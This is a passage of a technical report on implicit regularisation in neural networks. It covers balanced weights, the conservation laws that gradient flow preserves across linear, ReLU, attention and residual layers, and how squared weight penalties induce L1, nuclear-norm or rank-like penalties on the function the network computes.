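# Implicit regularisation, balanced weights and surrogate norm penalties in neural networks

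## Why training has to choose among many solutions

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach particular solutions among the many that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the training objective favours them. It matters for neural networks because they usually have far more parameters than they need to fit their training examples, and many of the possible fits would predict new examples badly. Much of the theory depends on balance, a condition in which successive layers of a network have weights of equal overall size. When the weights are balanced, a squared penalty on them is also a penalty on the function the network computes, and it favours functions that are simple in a specific sense, such as sparse or low-rank ones.

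### Networks, training and norms

A layered neural network turns an input vector into an output in stages. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and every layer except the last then applies a fixed function to each entry of the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer computes $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$. Each row of $W_1$ and the matching column of $W_2$ make up one hidden unit, or neuron. Without the ReLU, the network is linear and multiplies its input by the single matrix $W_2W_1$.

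The loss measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the right answers. Gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly moving all the weights $\theta$ a small step against the gradient, $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\nabla L(\theta_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. As the step size goes to zero, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$. Theorists tend to work with gradient flow because it is easier to analyse, but a computer can only take finite steps.

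This report uses several measures of the size of a vector or matrix. The L2 norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The corresponding measures for a matrix come from its singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The Schatten-$p$ norm is $(\sum_i s_i^p)^{1/p}$. At $p=2$ it is the Frobenius norm, which equals the L2 norm of all the matrix entries, and at $p=1$ it is the nuclear norm, or trace norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Below $p=1$ the formula gives only a quasi-norm, because the triangle inequality fails. As $p$ goes to zero, the sum $\sum_i s_i^p$ approaches the rank.

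### One equation, two unknowns

The smallest example of over-parameterisation is a single equation in two unknowns, $2x_1+x_2=2$. Its solutions form a line that includes (1, 0), (0, 2), (0.5, 1) and (10, −18). The squared loss $\tfrac12(2x_1+x_2-2)^2$ is zero along the whole line, so the loss alone does not determine which solution to choose.

A second criterion can choose among the solutions. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.8, 0.4), the foot of the perpendicular from the origin to the line. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (1, 0), whose L1 norm is 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4). Both unknowns are nonzero in the L2 solution, while the L1 solution is sparse, meaning that one of them is zero.

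Gradient flow converges to a particular solution, which depends on where it starts. The gradient of this loss is $(2x_1+x_2-2)$ times the vector (2, 1), so it is always parallel to (2, 1). A path that starts at the origin therefore moves only in that direction and stops where it meets the line of solutions, at (0.8, 0.4). This is the solution with the smallest L2 norm, although the loss contains no L2 term. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) prove in *Compressive Sensing* that, on any least-squares problem with fewer equations than unknowns, gradient flow converges to the solution nearest its starting point in L2 distance. From (0, 1), for example, it ends at (0.4, 1.2). The endpoint also depends on how the unknowns are written. If each is a product of two trainable numbers that start out equal, positive and tiny, gradient flow ends near (1, 0).

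### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation steers a learning method towards simpler solutions. Explicit regularisation does this by adding a penalty to the loss. With the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, the example above has the single minimiser $(4,2)/(5+\lambda)$. At $\lambda=1$ this is about (0.67, 0.33), which misses the equation by 1/3, and as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero it approaches (0.8, 0.4). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general result that a vanishing squared penalty and unpenalised gradient flow from the origin lead to the same solution. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, is equivalent to a squared penalty under plain gradient descent.

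Implicit regularisation produces a preference among solutions without an added penalty, through the training procedure and the way the weights enter the model. Papers differ on what the term covers. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, count early stopping and dropout (switching off random units during training) as sources of implicit regularisation, whereas the 2014 experiment below treats dropout as explicit, alongside weight decay. The theory of balanced weights mostly concerns a narrower sense, in which gradient-based training runs until the loss is as low as it will go, with nothing added.

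For each kind of model, theorists hope to find a function $R$ such that training ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest $R$. For least squares started at the origin, $R$ is the L2 norm. Chou and his co-authors doubt that such a function always exists, especially for deep nonlinear networks. The solution that training selects may also predict poorly on new inputs. If the data in the example came from the rule (1, 0), then (0.8, 0.4) fits the one training equation perfectly but predicts 0.8 for the new input (1, 0), where the right answer is 1.

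### The width experiment of 2014

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) tested whether this happens in real networks by changing only the number of hidden units. The textbook expectation was that test error, the error on examples held back from training, would fall as the network grew and then rise once the network had enough weights to overfit.

The experiments used ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 40,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the images reduced to 100 pixels. Training used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, batches of 100, and a step size that started at 0.1 and fell by one per cent after each pass through the data, with no weight decay or dropout. The experiments also used a slightly modified version of the usual classification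 loss that could reach zero, because the standard version only approaches zero as the weights grow without limit.

On MNIST, a network with 32 hidden units reached zero training error. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, it had 3,520 weights. Test error kept falling as more hidden units were added, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which happens from 455 units on.

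Larger networks can have lower test error even when the extra units are not needed to represent the true labelling. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* tested this by training a very small network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) on all the data and then replacing every label with that network's prediction, so that a small network could represent the truth exactly. Among networks trained on 2,000 images with these new labels, the larger ones still had lower test error. The trend persisted when five per cent of the labels were changed at random, which should have given a large network some noise to memorise. Weight decay improved the results slightly but did not remove the trend. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with conjugate gradients on the full training set, which has no batch noise, made almost no difference.

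This is good evidence that the number of weights does not limit what such networks learn in the way the textbook picture requires, but weaker evidence about what does. The paper suggests that training finds solutions of low complexity, perhaps low norm, but explicitly leaves open which notion of complexity is at work. It also states that most zero-error solutions of a large network would "horribly overfit", but the experiment did not sample such solutions.

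*Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) reports the same trend in ResNet18, a much deeper image network. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) repeats the MNIST experiment and also measures the L2 norm of the weights. The norm fell as the network grew to 128 hidden units and then rose with further width, while test error kept falling. If low norm explains why test error falls with width, the relevant norm must be something other than the raw L2 norm of the weights.

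### One function, many weights

The raw norm of the weights is unreliable because weights with very different norms can describe the same model. Suppose a model has one coefficient $x$, written as a product $x=uv$. Replacing $(u,v)$ by $(cu,v/c)$ leaves $x$ unchanged for any nonzero $c$. For $x=1$, the pairs (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) all describe the same model, but their squared norms are 2, about 100 and about 10,000.

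ReLU networks have the same freedom at every hidden unit, because $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for any positive $c$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights, and its bias if it has one, by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017), in *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, call two networks rescaling equivalent if a sequence of such operations turns one into the other. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings to a trained network with 20 hidden units. The average change in its output never exceeded about $10^{-17}$, which is rounding error. Linear networks have still more freedom. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, that any invertible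 matrix $G$ and its inverse can be inserted between two layers, since $W_2G^{-1}GW_1=W_2W_1$.

We can infer little about a function from the size of a network's weights until we choose which member of the family of rescaled networks that compute it to measure. One convention is to take the smallest value of the norm anywhere in the family. Another is to use the balanced member, in which each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm. For the sum of squared weights in a network with one hidden layer, both conventions select the same member. Terin's recipe balances a unit with incoming norm 4 and outgoing norm 1 by halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones, so both norms become 2.

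Some researchers treat invariance under rescaling as a desirable property of a measure, but not a required one. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) takes this view because rescaling is only one of several ways that different weights can give the same function.

Weights that give the same function can train very differently. Suppose the target for $x=uv$ is 2, the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-2)^2$ and the step size is 0.01. The starting points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give $x=1$. One step of gradient descent from (1, 1) gives (1.01, 1.01), which raises the product to about 1.02. The same step from (10, 0.1) gives (10.001, 0.2), which raises the product to 2.0002. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so in the second case the small weight doubles while the large one hardly changes.

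In a network with many units, this unevenness can affect both how fast training proceeds and which function it finds. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on MNIST from an ordinary random start and from a randomly rescaled copy of it, and stochastic gradient descent did far worse from the copy. Shrinking the step size does not remove the problem. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) notes that even gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, generally follows different paths from rescaling-equivalent starting points.

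### Two meanings of "surrogate"

A surrogate penalty replaces another penalty that is harder to optimise. In this literature, "surrogate" refers to two replacements, only one of which is exact.

The exact replacement puts a smooth penalty on factors in place of a non-smooth penalty on their product. The L1 penalty $|\beta|$ has a kink at zero. The kink is why L1 penalties produce coefficients that are exactly zero, and it is also why gradient descent handles them poorly: the updates oscillate around zero and fail to settle there. Kolb, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Edges*, avoid the kink by writing $\beta=uv$ and penalising $u^2+v^2$. Their illustration replaces

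$$(1-\tfrac32\beta)^2+2|\beta| \quad\text{with}\quad (1-\tfrac32uv)^2+u^2+v^2.$$

The first expression has its minimum value, 8/9, at $\beta=2/9$. The second has the same minimum value, at $u=v\approx0.47$ and $u=v\approx-0.47$, and $uv=2/9$ at both points. Kolb and colleagues prove that the local minima also correspond in their general setting, so the replacement adds no spurious ones. The two penalties are equal only where $|u|=|v|$. At $u=1$, $v=2/9$, the product is also 2/9, but the squared penalty is about 1.05 and the L1 penalty is about 0.44.

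The looser replacement uses the nuclear norm instead of the rank. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general, whereas minimising the nuclear norm is a convex problem that standard methods can solve. *Harnessing Structures in Big Data via Guaranteed Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2018) describes the nuclear norm as "a convex surrogate for the rank". *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007) shows that, among matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of the rank, meaning the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. The L1 norm has the same relation to the number of non-zero entries in a vector.

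An envelope can still rank solutions differently from the function it lies beneath. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0 and a matrix with singular values 0.5 and 0.5 have the same nuclear norm, but their ranks are 1 and 2. The same problem arises with vectors. The equation $2x_1+x_2=2$ has two solutions with a single non-zero entry, (1, 0) and (0, 2). Minimising the L1 norm returns (1, 0), which is wrong if the data came from (0, 2). Chou and colleagues state the exact condition for success, called the null space property. Minimising the L1 norm recovers every vector with at most $s$ non-zero entries if and only if, for each non-zero vector that makes the left-hand sides of the equations zero, any $s$ entries make up less than half of its L1 norm. Here (1, −2) makes the left-hand side zero, and its second entry makes up two thirds of its L1 norm, so the condition fails for $s=1$.

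The two replacements often occur in one argument. Neyshabur and colleagues recalled in 2014 that the nuclear norm of a matrix $W$ is the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2)$ over all factorisations $W=VU^\top$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. Someone who trains two factor matrices with weight decay, hoping for a low-rank product, relies first on this identity, which always holds if the factors have enough columns. They then rely on the nuclear norm in place of rank, which is reliable only when the measurements meet a condition like the null space property.

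## Balanced weights and why gradient flow preserves them

A squared penalty on two factors equals an L1 penalty on their product only where the factors have equal size, so it matters whether training keeps them equal. Under gradient flow, it does. Take a model with the single coefficient $x=uv$ and any differentiable loss $\ell(uv)$. Gradient flow then obeys

$$\dot u=-\ell'(uv)\,v,\qquad \dot v=-\ell'(uv)\,u,$$

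where the dot means a derivative with respect to time. Multiplying the first equation by $u$ and the second by $v$ makes the right-hand sides identical. So $u\dot u=v\dot v$, which means that $u^2-v^2$ never changes.

Factors that start equal in size therefore stay that way, and factors that start unequal keep the same difference between their squares. With a target of 2 for $uv$, gradient flow from (1, 1) ends at about (1.414, 1.414). From (10, 0.1), $u^2-v^2$ stays at 99.99, and gradient flow ends at about (10.0015, 0.19997).

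### The condition for linear networks

A linear network with $L$ layers computes the product matrix $W=W_L\cdots W_1$. Its weights are balanced if every pair of successive layers satisfies

$$W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}=W_lW_l^\top .$$

Each side is a square matrix with one row and one column for every hidden unit between the two layers. The diagonal entries match when each unit's incoming weights (a row of $W_l$) and outgoing weights (a column of $W_{l+1}$) have equal norm. The off-diagonal entries match when the inner product between any two units' outgoing weights equals the inner product between their incoming weights. The imbalance is the difference $D_l=W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top$.

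The condition comes from *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018), which imposes it on the starting weights and shows that it then holds throughout training. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) traces conserved quantities of this kind back to a 2014 analysis of linear networks by Saxe and colleagues.

The proof needs only the chain rule and a few multiplications. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, set it out in roughly this form. A small change $dW_l$ in one layer changes the product by $W_L\cdots W_{l+1}\,dW_l\,W_{l-1}\cdots W_1$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product matrix. Gradient flow then moves layer $l$ according to

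$$\dot W_l=-(W_L\cdots W_{l+1})^\top\, G\,(W_{l-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

Multiplying by $W_l^\top$ on the right moves $W_l$ into the last bracket:

$$\dot W_lW_l^\top=-(W_L\cdots W_{l+1})^\top\, G\,(W_l\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

The equation for layer $l+1$ has one factor fewer in the first bracket and one more in the last. Multiplying it by $W_{l+1}^\top$ on the left restores the missing factor:

$$W_{l+1}^\top\dot W_{l+1}=-(W_L\cdots W_{l+1})^\top\, G\,(W_l\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

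The right-hand sides are the same, so $\dot W_lW_l^\top=W_{l+1}^\top\dot W_{l+1}$. Adding each side's transpose to it gives $\frac{d}{dt}(W_lW_l^\top)=\frac{d}{dt}(W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1})$, so $D_l$ is constant.

The argument does not depend on the data or the form of the loss, as long as the weights affect the loss only through their product. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that the law holds for any two consecutive layers with no activation between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear. It therefore also covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune large models by training a product $AB$ of two thin matrices within the network. Nguyen and Montúfar point out that $A^\top A-BB^\top$ stays constant in LoRA.

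*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) includes the smallest case with an off-diagonal conservation law, a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. If the incoming weights are $w_1,w_2$ and the outgoing weights are $w_3,w_4$, gradient flow conserves $w_1^2-w_3^2$, $w_2^2-w_4^2$ and $w_1w_2-w_3w_4$. With $d$ hidden units instead of two, there are $d(d+1)/2$ constants but only $2d$ weights. At $d=4$ there are ten constants and eight weights, so the constants cannot all be independent.

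### What exact balance implies

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition $W_l=U_lS_lV_l^\top$. The columns of the orthogonal matrices $U_l$ and $V_l$ are its left and right singular vectors, and the diagonal matrix $S_l$ holds its singular values. For square layers the balance condition becomes

$$V_{l+1}S_{l+1}^2V_{l+1}^\top=U_lS_l^2U_l^\top .$$

Both sides are eigenvalue decompositions of one matrix. Adjacent layers must therefore have the same singular values, and we can choose the right singular vectors of layer $l+1$ to be the left singular vectors of layer $l$. (There is a choice to make only when a singular value repeats.) Inside the product, each $V_{l+1}^\top U_l$ is then the identity, and the whole chain collapses to

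$$W=U_L\,S^L\,V_1^\top .$$

In a balanced network with $L$ layers, each layer's singular values are the $L$-th roots of the product's. If the product of three layers has singular values 8 and 1, every layer has singular values 2 and 1. If the product has rank one, so does every layer. The same rule holds for layers of different shapes, apart from extra zero singular values.

Balance requires more than layers of equal norm. The matrices $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$ both have squared Frobenius norm 5, but they are not balanced, since $D_1=\mathrm{diag}(-3,3)$. Each layer scales up the direction that the other leaves unchanged. Their product is $2I$, and the balanced factorisation $W_1=W_2=\sqrt2\,I$ gives the same product with a squared norm of 4 per layer. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, prove that balanced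 weights have the smallest total squared norm for a given full-rank product.

Balanced weights can produce every matrix $W$ that a linear network can compute. If $W=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, we can set the last layer to $U\Sigma^{1/L}$, the first layer to $\Sigma^{1/L}V^\top$ and every layer between them to $\Sigma^{1/L}$. Rotating the hidden layers gives other balanced weights with the same product, and when the product has full rank, all balanced weights with that product arise this way. Arora and his co-authors wanted the balance condition because, when the layers align, they could write the motion of the product matrix in terms of the product alone.

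### The version for ReLU networks

With a ReLU between two layers, only part of the conservation law still holds. Du and colleagues proved that, at every hidden neuron, the squared norm of the incoming weights minus the squared norm of the outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow.

To see why, take one neuron and one training example. The neuron has incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $a$, and it receives the vector $z$ from the layer below. It computes $s=w\cdot z$ and adds $\sigma(s)\,a$ to the inputs of the next layer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to those inputs. The chain rule gives the gradients $\sigma(s)\,g$ for $a$ and $(g\cdot a)\,\sigma'(s)\,z$ for $w$. Under gradient flow,

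$$a\cdot\dot a=-(g\cdot a)\,\sigma(s),\qquad w\cdot\dot w=-(g\cdot a)\,\sigma'(s)\,s .$$

For the ReLU, $\sigma'(s)\,s=\sigma(s)$. Where $s$ is positive the slope is 1, and where $s$ is negative both sides are zero. At $s=0$ the equation holds whatever slope we assign to the kink. Therefore $\|w\|^2$ and $\|a\|^2$ change at the same rate, and $\|w\|^2-\|a\|^2$ is constant. The rates are equal for each example, and so for the average over a training set. A bias counts as one more incoming weight.

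Summing over the neurons of a layer shows that $\|W_l\|_F^2-\|W_{l+1}\|_F^2$ is constant too, so all layers of a balanced ReLU network without biases have the same Frobenius norm. However, the off-diagonal part of the conservation law for linear networks does not hold for ReLU networks, so the singular vectors of adjacent layers need not align and their singular values need not match.

The proof uses only one property of the activation, $\sigma'(s)\,s=\sigma(s)$, which also holds for the leaky ReLU, a variant with a small slope for negative inputs. The activation $\sigma(s)=s^r$ satisfies $\sigma'(s)\,s=r\,\sigma(s)$ instead, so the constant becomes $\|w\|^2-r\|a\|^2$, and balance naturally means $\|w\|^2=r\|a\|^2$ rather than equal norms. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that a wide class of deep networks with such activations has no other conserved quantities.

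### Why small starting weights are only nearly balanced

Gradient flow preserves the imbalance of the starting weights, so it cannot create exact balance, but it can make the imbalance negligible relative to the squared weights. Random weights of size $\varepsilon$ have an imbalance of order $\varepsilon^2$, which stays fixed while the weights grow to fit the data. For example, if $u$ starts at 0.02 and $v$ at 0.01, $u^2$ is four times $v^2$. When $uv$ reaches 2, $u^2/v^2$ has fallen to 1.00015, although $u^2-v^2$ is still 0.0003.

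Du and colleagues tested this on a three-layer ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs. They trained it for 10,000 steps of gradient descent on 1,000 examples with a squared loss. In one run they drew the initial weights with variance $10^{-4}$, which gives the three layers squared Frobenius norms of about 10, 1 and 0.1. The squared norms ended at 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The gap between the first two layers grew from about 9 to 9.85, while their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2. The gap between the last two shrank from about 0.9 to 0.19, so the law held only approximately with finite steps.

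In another run the three layers started with equal squared norms of about 0.1 and ended at 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. Du and colleagues also report that the gaps never exceeded 0.14, so 42.90 is probably a misprint for 43.90.

Standard initialisation schemes use much larger weights, with a variance of roughly one over the width of the layer. Du and colleagues note that the differences between squared norms are small under these schemes too. The full matrix condition, however, is far from satisfied. For two square layers of width $n$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$, the expected squared Frobenius norm is $2n+2$ for the imbalance and $2n+1$ for $W_1W_1^\top$ itself. The imbalance is therefore as large as the matrices being compared, and gradient flow will not reduce it. Theorems that assume exact balance in linear networks describe training well only when it starts from small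 or deliberately balanced weights. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that practical training meets their assumptions only "to a certain extent", and supported the approximation with experiments.

### The symmetry behind the law

The conserved quantities come from the rescaling symmetry. Changing $(u,v)$ to $(cu,v/c)$ leaves the loss unchanged, and for $c$ close to 1 this is a small move in the direction $(u,-v)$, so the loss has no slope in that direction. Gradient flow moves along the negative gradient, so its velocity is perpendicular to $(u,-v)$, which gives $u\dot u-v\dot v=0$ again. In the $(u,v)$ plane, weights with the same product $x$ lie on the hyperbola $uv=x$, while gradient flow follows hyperbolas on which $u^2-v^2$ is constant. Lindsey and Menon use this picture to show that the two families of curves cross at right angles everywhere.

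The matrix version works the same way. For any square matrix $A$ and any number $t$, replacing $W_l$ by $e^{tA}W_l$ and $W_{l+1}$ by $W_{l+1}e^{-tA}$ leaves the product unchanged. The velocity of gradient flow is therefore perpendicular to $(AW_l,-W_{l+1}A)$ for every $A$, which is equivalent to the equation $\dot W_lW_l^\top=W_{l+1}^\top\dot W_{l+1}$ from the proof.

Lindsey and Menon call the number of conservation laws surprising at first sight. Physicists expect such laws in Hamiltonian systems, such as planets moving without friction, where energy stays constant. In a gradient flow, the loss keeps falling. On a bowl such as $L=u^2+v^2$, every path ends at the bottom, so a continuous function that is conserved along each path must equal its value at the bottom everywhere, which makes it constant. With $x=uv$, the minima form curves and different paths can end at different points, so this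 argument no longer applies.

Noether's theorem (1918) links every continuous symmetry of a mechanical system to a conserved quantity. The link is weaker for gradient flow, as Nguyen and Montúfar show with a two-layer linear network whose factors are 2-by-2 matrices. This network has four independent one-parameter symmetries but only three independent conservation laws. Rotating the two hidden units into each other is a symmetry with no corresponding conservation law.

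A symmetry direction yields a conserved quantity only if it is the gradient of some function. The direction $(u,-v)$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12(u^2-v^2)$. For matrices, the direction $(AW_l,-W_{l+1}A)$ is a gradient when $A$ is symmetric, but not when $A$ generates a rotation. The step in the proof that adds the transpose discards exactly this rotational part. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that every conserved quantity that holds for all data sets generates a symmetry of the loss, at least locally. The converse requires the symmetry direction to be a gradient.

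The symmetry view also extends the balance condition beyond chains of matrices. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) generalise the condition to tree tensor networks, which replace the matrices with maps that take several inputs and the chain with a tree. They prove that gradient flow preserves the generalised condition.

### Which architectures have conservation laws

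*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) goes beyond linear and ReLU layers and works out the conservation laws for the parts of ResNets (image networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output) and of Transformers, the architecture of most language models. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) does the same for newer components. Both papers define a conservation law as a function of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow for every starting point and every data set. Finite steps make these quantities drift, and a simplified version of Adam, the most common optimiser, preserves hardly any of them.

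Marcotte and colleagues call a set of laws independent if their gradients are linearly independent at every point. The set is complete if, near any given point, every other law is a function of the laws in the set. Nguyen and Montúfar found a gap in the proof that this definition works as intended, and closed it.

The words "near any given point" are necessary. For $x=uv$, the curve $u^2-v^2=1$ has two separate branches, one with $u>0$ and one with $u<0$. Tran and colleagues note that a conserved function may take different values on the two branches, so it need not be a function of $u^2-v^2$ overall.

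Marcotte and colleagues check that a list of conservation laws is complete by counting directions. They start with the directions in which some data set could push the weights, then add those reachable by alternating between pushes, much as a driver moves a car sideways into a parking space by steering while going forwards and backwards. The number of independent laws is the number of weights minus the number of these directions. The network with 2-by-2 factors has eight weights. Data can push them in four directions and alternation adds a fifth, which leaves three laws.

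| Component | What gradient flow keeps constant | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers | Every entry of $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$ | Marcotte and colleagues |
| Two layers with a ReLU between them | For each hidden unit, incoming minus outgoing squared norm | Marcotte and colleagues |
| Two convolutions with a ReLU between them | For each hidden channel, the squared norm of all incoming filters minus that of all outgoing filters | Marcotte and colleagues |
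| Attention, one head | Every entry of $Q^\top Q-K^\top K$ and $V^\top V-O^\top O$ | Marcotte and colleagues |
| Attention with rotary position encoding | For each pair of columns, the squared norm in $Q$ minus that in $K$; every entry of $V^\top V-O^\top O$ | Tran and colleagues |
| Softmax classification layer | For each input feature, the sum of its weights over all classes | Marcotte and colleagues |
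| Two layers with GELU or SiLU between them | Nothing | Tran and colleagues |
| SwiGLU block, $A\,(\mathrm{SiLU}(Bx)\odot Cx)$ | For each hidden unit, the squared norm in $A$ minus that in $C$ | Tran and colleagues |

Most entries follow from which weights we can rescale against each other. A convolution applies one filter at many positions, so only a whole channel can be rescaled. An attention head mixes a sequence of input vectors $X$ by computing $\mathrm{softmax}(XQK^\top X^\top)XVO^\top$. The matrices $Q$ and $K$ enter only through their product, as do $V$ and $O$, so each pair behaves like a two-layer linear network. Rotary encoding rotates pairs of columns by angles that depend on position, so we can only rescale or rotate each pair of columns, and only the rescaling gives a conservation law.

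GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of the ReLU, but $\sigma(cz)$ is not $c\,\sigma(z)$ for them, so they have no rescaling symmetry. SwiGLU, which many current language models use, multiplies a SiLU output and a linear output entry by entry (written $\odot$ in the table). Scaling up the linear matrix $C$ can be offset by scaling down $A$, but $B$ is not part of any conservation law.

Unlike balance, the law for the classification layer comes from the softmax. The softmax turns scores into probabilities, which do not change when the same number is added to every score. The gradients of the loss with respect to the scores therefore sum to zero, and so do the changes to the weights that connect one input feature to all the classes.

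For attention with several heads, Marcotte and colleagues showed that the one-head laws hold in each head, but left open whether there are others. Tran and colleagues gave a proof that there are no others. Nguyen and Montúfar object that this proof does not justify its last step, which goes from the equations that a law must satisfy to the claim that every solution is locally a function of the known laws. They give their own proof, which also covers attention in which several query matrices share one key matrix.

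A block with a skip connection, which computes $x+g(x)$, has the same conservation laws as $g$ alone, because the added $x$ does not depend on the weights and so does not change any gradient direction. Marcotte and colleagues also prove that, in a deep network of such blocks, the laws that involve the weights of only one block are exactly the laws of that block in isolation.

The conservation laws disappear for a pair made up of the last layer of one block and the first layer of the next. In a plain linear chain, these two layers would balance. With a skip connection, the second layer receives the output of the first plus the signal that bypassed it. Scaling the first layer up and the second down would shrink the bypassing signal's contribution, so this rescaling no longer preserves the network's output. Marcotte and colleagues prove that no non-constant function of these two layers alone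 is conserved. Their theorem assumes a squared loss, first-layer filters as long as the input signal, and rows in the second block's first layer that are not multiples of one another.

This leaves open whether a law could involve many blocks at once. Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for such laws in networks with two residual blocks and found none when the input had more than one dimension. With a one-dimensional input, there can be extra laws. For example, a network with two one-neuron blocks has four weights and two block laws. In the region where three of the weights share a sign, every data set pushes the weights along a single line, so there are three laws.

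Even for deep linear networks, the list of conserved quantities may be incomplete. For $L$ square layers of width $D$ with a full-rank product, the balance conditions give $(L-1)D(D+1)/2$ conserved quantities. Nguyen and Montúfar's best upper bound on the number is $(L-1)D^2$, nearly twice as many when $D$ is large. Neither Marcotte and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues cover the normalisation layers of practical Transformers.

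## How a squared penalty on factors becomes a penalty on their product

The smallest squared norm among all the weights that compute a function depends only on the function, so we can treat it as a penalty on the function itself. This is the induced penalty, which many papers call the representation cost. For a model whose weights $\theta$ compute the function $f_\theta$, it is

$$R(f)=\min\{\|\theta\|^2 : f_\theta=f\}.$$

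Suppose we minimise a loss plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. All weights $\theta$ that compute the same function $f$ have the same loss. Let $R(f)$ be the smallest $\|\theta\|^2$ among them. Minimising over weights then gives the same functions as minimising the loss plus $\lambda R(f)$ over functions. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, start from this equivalence and work out $R$ for several architectures. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, develop a theory for arbitrary models. They define the penalty with an infimum because a minimum may not exist, and they extend it to functions that a model can approximate but not compute exactly. Neither complication arises for the linear networks below.

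### A single coefficient

For a coefficient $x=uv$, the induced penalty follows from the identity

$$u^2+v^2=2|uv|+(|u|-|v|)^2 .$$

The penalty $u^2+v^2$ equals $2|uv|+(|u|-|v|)^2$. The last term is zero when $|u|=|v|$ and positive otherwise, so the smallest penalty for a product $x=uv$ is $2|x|$, and only balanced weights achieve it. For $uv=4$, the weights (4, 1) have a penalty of 17, while (2, 2) have a penalty of $8=2\cdot|4|$.

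With $D$ factors, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means takes the place of this identity. The average of $w_1^2,\dots,w_D^2$ is at least the $D$-th root of their product, which is $|x|^{2/D}$. Hence

$$w_1^2+\dots+w_D^2\;\ge\;D\,|x|^{2/D},$$

with equality exactly when all the factors have the same absolute value.

Adding factors increases the relative penalty on small nonzero coefficients. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the penalty if $x$ is a single weight, 0.02 if it has two factors and 0.4 if it has four. At zero, the slope of the penalty is 0 for one weight, 2 for two factors and infinite for three or more. Setting a weakly useful coefficient to exactly zero can therefore reduce the penalised loss.

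This effect depends on the balance between the factors. For a product $x=uv$, the penalty $u^2+v^2$ satisfies $(u^2+v^2)^2=4x^2+(u^2-v^2)^2$. If $\delta=u^2-v^2$ is fixed and nonzero, the penalty on $x$ is $\sqrt{4x^2+\delta^2}$, which is smooth at zero. With $\delta=15$, the value for $u=4$ and $v=1$, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.01 adds only about 0.00001 to the penalty. The squared norm behaves like an L1 penalty only when the imbalance $|\delta|$ is small compared with $|x|$, and gradient flow on the loss alone does not change $\delta$.

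### The matrix identity

Let $A$ be a matrix of rank $r$ with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and suppose that every hidden layer of a linear network has at least $r$ units. Then

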